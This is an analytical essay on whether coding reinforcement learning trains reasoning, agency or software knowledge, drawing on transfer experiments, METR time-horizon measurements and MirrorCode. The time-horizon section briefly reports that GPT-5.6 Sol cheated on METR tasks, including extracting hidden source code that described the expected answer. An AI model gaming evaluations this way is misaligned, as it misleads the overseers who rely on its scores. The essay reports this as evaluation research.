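Most of the experiments so far tested models on the kind of work they had trained on. Such tests can't settle the dispute, because under every view, practice on repositories should raise scores on repositories. The views differ on what should happen in other work. If coding RL trains reasoning, a coding agent should also improve at maths and science questions answered without tools. If it trains agency, the agent should improve at long tasks outside software, such as reconciling a year of invoices. If it mostly teaches software work, neither score should change much. The stage view fits several outcomes, since the shared skill could be broad or narrow.

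Surge AI has tested the agency view in reverse, by checking whether a model can learn to carry out long tasks from office work and then use that skill on code. The model should be able to do this if the skill is general.

### From office work to code

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open Alibaba model, on 363 tasks from 27 categories of professional work, such as editing spreadsheets, searching the web and scheduling. None of the tasks involved software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 turns. A program checked the final files against several criteria and gave partial credit.

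The original model completed these tasks too rarely to learn from a pass/fail reward, so the team first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model, at the same tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model then made eight attempts at each task, or about 2,900 in total.

A companion paper on the same run, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, adds two benchmarks to the results.

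| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks kept out of training | Office work | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Serving customers with tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Hard software repairs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% |

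The most surprising result is on SWE-Bench Pro, where the trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed. The net gain was only about 42 of the 731 tasks, so the trained model must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split of 77 to 35 is very unlikely to come from chance variation in the test, although a second training run could still turn out differently.

Mehta and colleagues later got a gain of about the same size on the same benchmark by training on code. But their model started from a much higher score, where gains may be harder to get.

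The office tasks can't have taught the model much about repositories, so it seems to have become a better software agent without learning more about software. This weakens the claim that higher scores on software tasks must come from software knowledge. The result shows that there may be a general skill to teach, but not that coding RL teaches it.

### Goal-directed execution

Ritchie's team calls the skill "goal-directed execution", roughly the ability to stay on track through a long task. They describe the work as a loop in which the agent sets a goal, acts, updates its picture of the situation and compares that picture with the goal. A large goal breaks into smaller ones, each with its own loop. When the team mapped one successful attempt at an office task this way, they counted 53 loops nested up to ten levels deep, although the agent had made only 42 tool calls. The idea resembles a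 psychological model from 1960, in which people test a situation, act on it and test again until they are satisfied.

The team divides the skill into four parts. For each part, it gives two cases in which the original model failed and the trained model succeeded, one from office work and one from software.

| Part | Meaning | Failure in office work | Failure in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal formation | Choosing the right next target | Divided two columns the wrong way round, got conversion rates above 100% and carried on | Rewrote a database feature that existing functions already provided |
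| State construction | Gathering and keeping the facts that matter | Discarded spreadsheet values because the cells held formulas | Used a name that the file hadn't imported, then changed the test set-up instead of the code |
| Goal stability | Keeping to the main requirements during a local repair | Ruled out a first-year course, then chose it while fixing an overloaded term | Wrote a correct parser, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test |
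| Verification | Getting evidence that the result is right | Made a list of 44 books from part of a catalogue without checking the rest | Moved some functions without looking for code that still called the old ones |

The failures look alike across the two kinds of work, but the team picked the clearest examples from the 103 tasks that only the trained model solved. Surge AI's paired coding attempts have the same weakness. The four categories also came from reading these cases, so the cases can't serve as an independent test of the categories.

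Counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are better evidence.

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Average position of the first test (0% is the start of the attempt) | 70.8% | 62.0% |
| Attempts with further edits after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Searches and file reads per attempt | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text that the agent had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
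| Files changed by both the agent and the developers | 2.69 | 3.08 |
| Lines added by the final patch, on average | 415.5 | 111.7 |

A formal test here means a command that starts a standard testing program. The original model could already run one, and did so in over a third of its attempts. Training on office work made it do so about twice as often. That fits the agency view well, because the model seems to have learned when to check its work rather than how. The share of tasks it solved rose much less than the share it tested, so many of the extra tests evidently didn't lead to a correct fix.

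The other counts are harder to interpret. A few very large patches could account for much of the original model's average of 415 lines, and shorter patches aren't always better. The team found no way to count goal stability, so the evidence for it consists of selected cases.

Much of this list could also count as reasoning. Realising that a conversion rate above 100% must be wrong is an inference, and so is working out which code a change will affect. Ritchie and colleagues didn't test the model on maths or science without tools, so its reasoning may have improved too. At least one of the four parts may not need practice at acting. According to Mehta and colleagues, earlier work at Surge AI trained a model to follow complicated written instructions in single turns. The model's largest gain, 22.1 points, was on remembering instructions over a multi-turn conversation, which sounds a lot like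 goal stability.

One detail in the companion paper favours the agency view. In an earlier set of scores, the BFCL-V4 gains were largest on the agentic and multi-turn questions, at about five points each, while scores in two other categories fell slightly. Better reasoning alone would probably have raised scores more evenly across the categories.

### What the office run leaves open

This was a single training run on one model, and the team didn't train another copy on an equal amount of coding data. We therefore don't know whether office work is a good way to improve a coding agent or whether almost any long training would have done the same. Ritchie and colleagues accept that greater persistence or better instruction-following could explain part of the gain.

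The warm-up is a bigger problem. By the end of training, the Qwen model had learned from about as many of Kimi K2.6's attempts as its own. Kimi-Dev showed that a few thousand recorded attempts can change an agent a great deal, and Kimi's attempts could have passed on its habit of checking its work. If Kimi had picked up that habit from software training, some of the benefit of coding practice would have reached the Qwen model through Kimi's attempts at spreadsheet tasks, even though the 363 tasks contained no software.

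Testing the model between the warm-up and the reinforcement learning would have helped to show how much each stage contributed to the transfer. But both papers compare only the original and finished models, and the companion paper says the experiment was "not designed to attribute the observed transfer to either stage in isolation." The result therefore supports transfer from office training as a whole, but doesn't show that the reinforcement learning caused it.

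The companion paper also reports that the training categories included terminals and bash, the command language that coding agents use, so some of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro could come from practice with the same tool. If so, it is odd that scores on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists entirely of command-line work, rose by only 2.8 points.

The reward counted effort as well as the fraction of criteria met. An attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. This encouraged the model to keep working and submit something, which could help on almost any agent benchmark. The reward did not specifically favour running tests, so it explains the change in testing less well.

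The model's performance declined in a second and third pass over the same tasks, which Mehta and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. If there is a general skill to learn here, the model seems able to learn only a limited amount of it from these 363 tasks.

### Reasoning practice without tools

An early experiment by the Russian company Yandex suggests that agency takes more than good reasoning and an introduction to tools. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training a model on long written solutions to hard problems in maths and programming, with no tool use in the data. The developers then gave this model and a Qwen base model the same introductory training as agents. The Yandex model did substantially worse on most agentic benchmarks.

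Poor reasoning is an unlikely explanation. The finished model matched or beat the Qwen model on four of five tests of hard maths and programming, although the early version may have been weaker. But the two models differed in design and training text, and Qwen's training text could have included recorded agent attempts. The developers also give no scores for this comparison.

The next step is more informative because it involves only Yandex's own model. When the developers added examples of tool use to the earlier training, most of the gap to Qwen closed. They also gave versions with and without these examples the same introductory training, then ran reinforcement learning on both. The version with the examples trained more stably and ended at a higher level. This agrees with NVIDIA's mid-training comparison, where adding recorded agent attempts helped much more than adding software text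 alone.

Another result in the same report seems to suggest the opposite. After the final version of the reasoning stage, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%, and its single-attempt scores on the non-software agent benchmarks rose by 1.4 to 7.9 points. The developers say the stage's benefits "extend to agentic tasks", but elsewhere they describe the stage as covering both reasoning and agentic interaction, so the gains can't be credited to reasoning alone.

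Yandex's reasoning stage trained the model by imitation. A model that had practised reasoning through trial and error might adapt to tools more easily, as Kimi-Dev did with few agent examples. Still, the Yandex result counts against the strong claim that good reasoning makes a good agent almost automatically.

### What agent training does to reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite question in a small experiment at the University of Maryland. In *Agentic Critical Training*, they trained Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as cleaning a spoon and putting it on a table. They then tested the model on maths and on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. The training included neither subject.

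| Training | Household tasks | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 51.5% | 86.9% |
| Imitation | 85.7% | 44.6% | 87.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 52.4% | 87.1% |
| Choosing between two actions | 62.1% | 53.4% | 87.7% |

Training the model to imitate expert attempts made it much better at chores but lowered its science score by seven points. The expert attempts contained short actions and little written reasoning, and the team suspects that copying them disrupted the model's habit of reasoning at length. On one physics problem, the imitation-trained model wrote nearly 38,000 characters and then guessed wrong. Reinforcement learning after the imitation returned the science score to its starting level. This fits NVIDIA's argument that training a model on its own attempts does less damage to its other skills.

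The last row shows the method the paper is named after. At each step of an expert's attempt, the model saw the expert's action and one of its own in random order. It reasoned about the two and then picked one, earning most of the reward only if it picked the expert's. The trained model had the highest average on both reasoning tests, and the team concludes that training on agent data can improve general reasoning.

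The gains are too small to support a strong conclusion. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.9 points is fewer than four questions, and 0.8 points on MATH-500 is four problems. By the definitions used here, the training was also reasoning training about an agent's decisions rather than agentic training, because the model answered one question at a time and never saw what its choice would have done.

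The imitation and reinforcement learning rows are more informative about agency. Together, the two steps raised success at chores by 44 points, while the reasoning scores barely changed. A model can evidently become a far better agent in one setting without becoming measurably better at reasoning. But what it learned may also be narrow. ALFWorld has only six types of task, and the model may have learned only how the game works, just as a coding agent may learn only how to do software work.

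Skill at judging actions also didn't fully carry over to taking them. After practising only the choice between two actions, the model picked the expert's action 86.5% of the time on new examples, up from 45.0%. As an agent, it completed only 62.1% of the chores, far fewer than the imitator. When the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning, it still picked the expert's action 80.8% of the time, so most of its improvement in judgement didn't depend on long written reasoning.

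Practising the choice before imitation and reinforcement learning raised success at chores from 94.3% to 96.2%, and the score on a simulated science laboratory from 30.5 to 34.6. Extra reinforcement learning of the same length lowered both scores. This modestly supports the stage view, since practice at judging single steps made the later agent training more effective.

### Coding agents on other work

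The office, household and Yandex results all leave out the case that matters most here, an agent trained only on code and then tested on other work. Single-turn repair training gave no firm gain outside software in either SWE-RL or *Nemotron-Cascade*. Most tests of agents have used coding or similar tasks. Mehta and colleagues' six benchmarks are all coding or terminal work, and Yang and colleagues tested Kimi-Dev's transfer only on other software tasks.

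*SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on software tasks alone, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 39.4%. Its score also rose from 15.8% to 17.0% on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on working websites, and from 18.1% to 19.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching through documents to answer hard questions.

Both gains are within the range of chance. When two models each attempt the same number of tasks once, the difference in their scores has a 95% margin of roughly

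$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the average success rate and $n$ is the number of tasks. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions, so the margin is nearly four points, three times the gain. The WebArena margin is about the same. A gain of 15 points on software and about one on web tasks is roughly what we would expect if the training had mostly taught software work.

During training, the agent learned to search more and take more turns. The habit of taking more turns did carry over to BrowseComp-Plus, where the average rose from 3.7 to 4.6, but this hardly improved its answers. Behaviour can evidently transfer without bringing much success, which is a reason to be careful with the counts from the office run. The developers didn't report a test of maths or science without tools.

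Xiaomi's coding agent, which also improved in maths and general reasoning, comes closest to a full test. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, it got better at other agentic tasks as well. Taken at face value, these gains contradict the software view and support both of the others. But the developers describe no comparison run trained on other material, so reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same effect.

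Another result in the same report makes a large gain in general reasoning less likely. Xiaomi trained several specialist models and used them to teach a single final model. On GPQA-Diamond and another broad test of knowledge, the best teacher was the model from which the final training started, not any of the specialists. If the coding agent had become much better at science questions, it would probably have been the better teacher, unless the developers never considered it for that role.

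On training with tools in general, *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) concludes that tool use learned in one domain helps on a variety of reasoning tasks. But a model that solves a problem better with a tool hasn't necessarily become better at reasoning without one.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to train an agent only on code, with suitable comparison runs, and then test it on both long non-software tasks and pure reasoning. A good version would start with several copies of one model and spend the same amount of computing on each:

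- One copy would repair bugs as an agent in real repositories.
- Another would repair the same bugs in single turns, with the right files in the prompt.
- A third would solve maths problems without tools.
- The last would do long office tasks with no command line.

To avoid the problem with the office run, either no copy would imitate another model first, or all copies would imitate the same examples and retake the tests before the reinforcement learning. Repeating each run at least three times would show how much the results vary by chance. Every copy would take the same tests, including long tasks in a harness that none of them had used. The maths and science tests should accept correct answers in any layout, to keep formatting from inflating the results as it did with SWE-RL.

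The scores of the repository agent would bear on the three views as follows.

| Long non-software tasks | Maths and science without tools | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Improve | No change | Coding RL mainly trains agency |
| No change | Improve | It mainly trains reasoning |
| No change | No change | It mostly teaches software work |
| Improve | Improve | It trains both, or something that helps with both |

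The last outcome would be the hardest to interpret, but the other copies would help explain it. If the single-turn copy improved just as much on the long tasks, acting in a terminal would have added little, which would support the reasoning view. If that copy improved only in maths and science, the agency would have come from acting in the terminal. If the maths copy matched the repository agent everywhere outside software, training on coding would have no special benefit there.

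The tests would have to be large. With 100 tasks and a success rate of about 30%, the formula above gives a margin of 13 points, which is larger than most of the gains described here. Detecting a gain of three points would take about 1,800 tasks, or fewer if the researchers ran each task several times and compared the copies task by task.

Much of what is needed to test this already exists. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a system that trains agents for software, web research and everyday applications with the same code and settings, changing only the tasks. Xiaomi has released about 3,000 software tasks and 1,000 office-type tasks for reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses one 9-billion-parameter model as the starting point for separate runs on different kinds of work. But that model had already been trained to imitate a larger one on both coding and general tasks, so it may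 have gained much of any general skill before the reinforcement learning began. Starting from a model without that training would make the effect of reinforcement learning easier to isolate.

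## What time horizons measured on software tasks show

The best-known evidence that AI agents have improved comes from tests of finished models, not from controlled training runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and estimates how long a task each one can complete. These time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. Many people treat them as a measure of autonomy, but better reasoning or more knowledge of software could also have lengthened them, and the developers of the leading models publish little about their training.

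### From human working times to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts by timing skilled professionals on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If two contractors fixed the calendar bug in one hour and four hours, its length would be two hours. Contractors are new to the code, which slows them down. On repairs to METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At that rate, the calendar program's maintainer might fix the same bug in 7 to 24 minutes.

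A model then attempts each task several times in a harness, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

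METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. With $\beta$ at 0.6, roughly the average across models, the curve makes these predictions:

| Time a human needs | Compared with the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 34 minutes | A quarter | 77% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | Half | 65% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | Equal | 50% |
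| 4 hours 34 minutes | Double | 35% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | Four times | 23% |

The curve reaches 80% success at about 28 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their own data.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so something besides length affected how hard the tasks were for the model.

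### The tasks and the latest estimates

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take a person 30 seconds or less, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, mostly from the HCAST collection, take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour machine-learning research problems. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

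Apart from the very short ones, the tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. All have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

Recent horizons are long and very uncertain. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the tasks in the suite, so few were left to show where its limit lay. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's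 abilities.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November 2026, which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, so the single figure of one week for GPT-6 Astra also needs caution.

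Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the January version of the suite. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period since 2019.

The trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. When METR changed its task suite for Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from a little over two hours to about three and a half. METR (2026) later corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

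The same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder for a model at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

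### Why one number can't separate the skills

METR's formula describes each model's overall ability with one number, the horizon, so it can't record which skill improved. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps and that any mistake the model fails to repair ruins the result. The model makes a mistake at 2% of steps and repairs half of them, leaving a 1% chance of ruin at each step. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, since $0.99^{69}$ is about 0.5. Three quite different improvements would roughly double its horizon:

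- Better reasoning halves the mistakes, to 1% of steps, and the model still repairs half of them. It can now manage about 138 steps.
- Better recovery, which is part of agency as a competence, raises the share of mistakes it repairs from a half to three-quarters. It still makes as many mistakes, but it can also manage about 138 steps.
- Better knowledge of software lets it do the same work in half as many steps. It can still manage only 69, but they are enough for a task that takes a person twice as long.

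Real tasks are less tidy than this chain, and METR's logistic curve falls more gradually than the chain's would. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* also suggests that longer tasks may be harder because they require getting more steps right. If so, any of the three views can explain a rising horizon.

METR's explanation of the trend includes both reasoning and agency. Kwa and colleagues attribute it mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, without estimating how much each contributed. They based this partly on reading 63 failed attempts, 31 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's, which looks like an improvement in agency. But o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for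 GPT-4, and errors in reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 7 of its failures, compared with 6 of GPT-4's.

o1 could do many of the tasks that GPT-4 failed, so its own failures were on harder tasks. The counts therefore don't show that o1 was less persistent or no better at reasoning. Comparing the two models' mistakes on the same tasks would show more clearly what had improved.

Kwa's team also rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people equally long. They struggled particularly when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Those are weaknesses in agency, although performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

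### Horizons outside software

If models had become much better at long tasks of every kind, they should also handle long tasks on websites and in desktop programs. In July 2025, METR tested how far its trend extended by estimating time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest programming, maths contests and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
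| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

This grouping seems to favour the reasoning view. Software horizons were close to those for maths and science questions, which a model can answer by thinking alone, while horizons for computer use were much shorter. A model with good general agency would presumably have done better at computer use.

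But computer use also depends on skills that are neither reasoning nor agency. Inaccurate mouse clicks featured in 75% of the failures that the OSWorld benchmark's developers examined. METR notes that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models could read a page's underlying structure. Measuring tasks by how long they take people also distorts the comparison. People click through menus quickly, so a task with a dozen actions may count as a minute's work, while a maths problem that takes a person an hour may need no actions at all.

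The estimates were also rough. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR had to assume how steeply success fell as tasks got longer. A METR researcher estimated the times for one set of maths questions partly from experience of taking the exam. METR therefore treats any single benchmark's result as noisy and puts more weight on the similar growth across benchmarks.

Scores from 2026 show that maths and software ability can still differ within one model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on indexes that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If software work mainly tested general reasoning, we would expect the best model at maths to lead in software too. But Fable's lead is only three points,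 so this is modest evidence that software work requires something more.

METR's November update compared work that a program can check with work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to assess, and the staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

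These results don't clearly support either side of the dispute. Weighing a philosophical argument is reasoning, and designing an evaluation involves reasoning and planning. Models were weak at both tasks, perhaps because neither has a quick test of success that reinforcement learning could use.

### Do developers train on the same kinds of task?

The suite's tasks closely resemble those in coding RL, since both need clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them "easy to improve on via RL". Horizons could therefore have grown partly because developers trained models on similar tasks.

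*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, points out that the leading models' horizons rose that year from about one hour to about four, a range in which the suite had only 14 tasks. Solving one more task therefore raised the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. According to public descriptions, most tasks of about this length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, both of which developers had reasons to train on anyway. The essay doesn't claim that any developer trained specifically to raise its METR score.

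Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how much a few tasks could affect a horizon estimate. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at only 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. According to the essay, Anthropic may have limited the model's cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, the low estimate partly reflected a weakness in cybersecurity rather than a general inability to work for longer.

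The essay also suggested that METR's choice of a logistic curve may have more or less guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR employee replied that other curves produce one too, because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen steadily. That answers the objection to the curve but not the one about the choice of tasks. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number and limited range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

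Another result in the original paper is consistent with the training objection. Kwa's team applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks closely resemble those used in repository training. For models released in 2024, horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's suite. Extra training on similar tasks could explain the faster growth, but the team suggests that the benchmark's time estimates may have been too low for its easier tasks.

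Even if models were trained this way, repairing repositories could have taught them habits that also help with other work, as the office-work experiment suggests. The objection is a bigger problem for forecasts, because progress on METR's tasks may not carry over to work that is harder for developers to train models on.

### A search for what makes tasks easy

A 2026 analysis examined why some of METR's tasks are easier for AI than their length would suggest. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each HCAST and RE-Bench task and rate it on about 25 properties, nearly all of them yes-or-no. These included whether the task resembled those on which leading models had probably trained, whether it required new ideas, whether an agent could easily check its score, and whether the agent could improve its answer in small steps.

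The researcher then compared the ratings with how much better or worse four models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) did than their fitted curves predicted. The only property that significantly predicted the difference was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it barely reached significance on just one of three measures.

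This is weak evidence against the training objection. GPT-5.4 could only guess which tasks resembled the developers' training data, because it had no access to that data. The suite also contains only software-related tasks that a program can score, so most of them probably resemble the training tasks to some degree. Comparing these tasks with unfamiliar kinds of work would be more informative than comparing them with one another.

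The method would also miss a benefit that all the tasks shared. If training on similar work had doubled a model's horizon across the whole suite, the fitted curve would have shifted by the same amount, and no individual task would have looked unexpectedly easy.

The data were noisy, and the margins of error were wide enough to hide smaller effects. Many of the properties were hard to define, the researcher checked only some of the ratings, and errors in the human times made some tasks look easier or harder than they were. Models also scored zero whenever they cheated, even on tasks they might have solved honestly.

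For the same reasons, the analysis doesn't support the training objection either. But it makes it less likely that one simple property explains most of the differences between these tasks. The researcher still suspects that closeness to training and the chance to improve a solution step by step both matter.

### MirrorCode and work inside AI companies

In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) presents the benchmark of the same name as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI. In each task, a model has to rebuild an existing open-source program without seeing the original code or using the internet. Hidden tests then check whether the new program behaves like the original.

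Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. One success doesn't establish a 50% horizon, but even the low end of the estimate is far beyond the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 a few months earlier.

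Progress has also been fast. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI believes the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. In one attempt, a model worked on a single program for 19 days without a break.

Models do better on MirrorCode than on METR's main suite, and METR has suggested two reasons. MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that the agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. The first reason would mean that agents can work for a very long time if they can tell whether they are right, while the second would mean that the result owes more to practice at this kind of software work. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

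Models may also have memorized some of the original programs, since the code is public. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

A task that takes weeks also isn't always one long chain of dependent steps. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. Rebuilding a toolkit with 40 commands falls in between, since the commands share some code but a team could divide up much of the work. It requires persistence, but perhaps less long-range planning than the length of the task suggests.

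Models seem to have much shorter horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on internal tasks at OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from METR's measurements. For the same models, at 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

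The projected horizons came from a general index of AI ability, not from running METR's tasks, so part of the gap could be an error in the conversion. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam considers. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. The employees' tasks are largely technical, so a lack of software knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Unclear goals and missing context could explain it, and both make it harder to reason correctly and to decide what to do next.

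## Dividing the credit between reasoning and agentic training

The share of time-horizon growth that came from reasoning training rather than agentic training depends on how we label coding RL and on which kind of training we count first. Even with those choices settled, we can't calculate it from public data. The figure would be useful to forecasters and to anyone who hopes to advance one kind of training and hold back the other, since a single time horizon doesn't show which skills improved.

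### Where to file coding RL

Suppose a developer's models go from a 15-minute horizon to a four-hour one, which is four doublings, and we know that maths problems produced one doubling, coding RL two and office tasks one. These numbers are invented, and real developers don't publish such a clear breakdown.

| If we count coding RL as | Reasoning's share | Agentic training's share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 75% | 25% |
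| Agentic training | 25% | 75% |
| Half of each | 50% | 50% |

Two people could agree on every fact about these models and still give reasoning shares that differ threefold, depending on how they classify coding training. Classifying it by format would give them the same shares, but wouldn't show what the training taught. For instance, NVIDIA's single-turn repair training slightly raised its model's score as an agent. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, avoids the choice by treating reasoning, coding and coding agents as separate stages.

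Other analyses make the choice without discussing it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) splits METR's time horizons into a "base" part and a "reasoning" part, with no part for agentic training. Its data include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI built for long coding tasks, so any contribution from that model's agentic training must be counted in one of the two parts.

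The split also depends on whether the gain is measured in minutes or in doublings. In minutes, the first of the four doublings adds 15 of the 225 gained and the last adds 120, so maths, which accounts for one doubling, would get 7% of the credit if it came first and 53% if it came last. In doublings, it gets 25% either way.

### Training that works better in combination

The doublings add up in that example, but the two kinds of training may make each other more effective. To fix a bug, a model has to both explore the project and understand what it finds, so getting better at one helps little if it can't do the other. A second invented example shows the share of test tasks that four copies of a model solve.

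| | No agentic training | Agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| **No reasoning training** | 10% | 25% |
| **Reasoning training** | 20% | 60% |

Together, the two kinds of training add 50 points, and we can correctly divide the credit in two ways. If we count reasoning training first, it adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%) and agentic training adds the other 40. If we count agentic training first, it adds 15 and reasoning training adds 35.

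A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. It averages each member's contribution over every possible order:

$$\text{Reasoning} = \frac{(20-10)+(60-25)}{2} = 22.5 \qquad \text{Agentic} = \frac{(25-10)+(60-20)}{2} = 27.5$$

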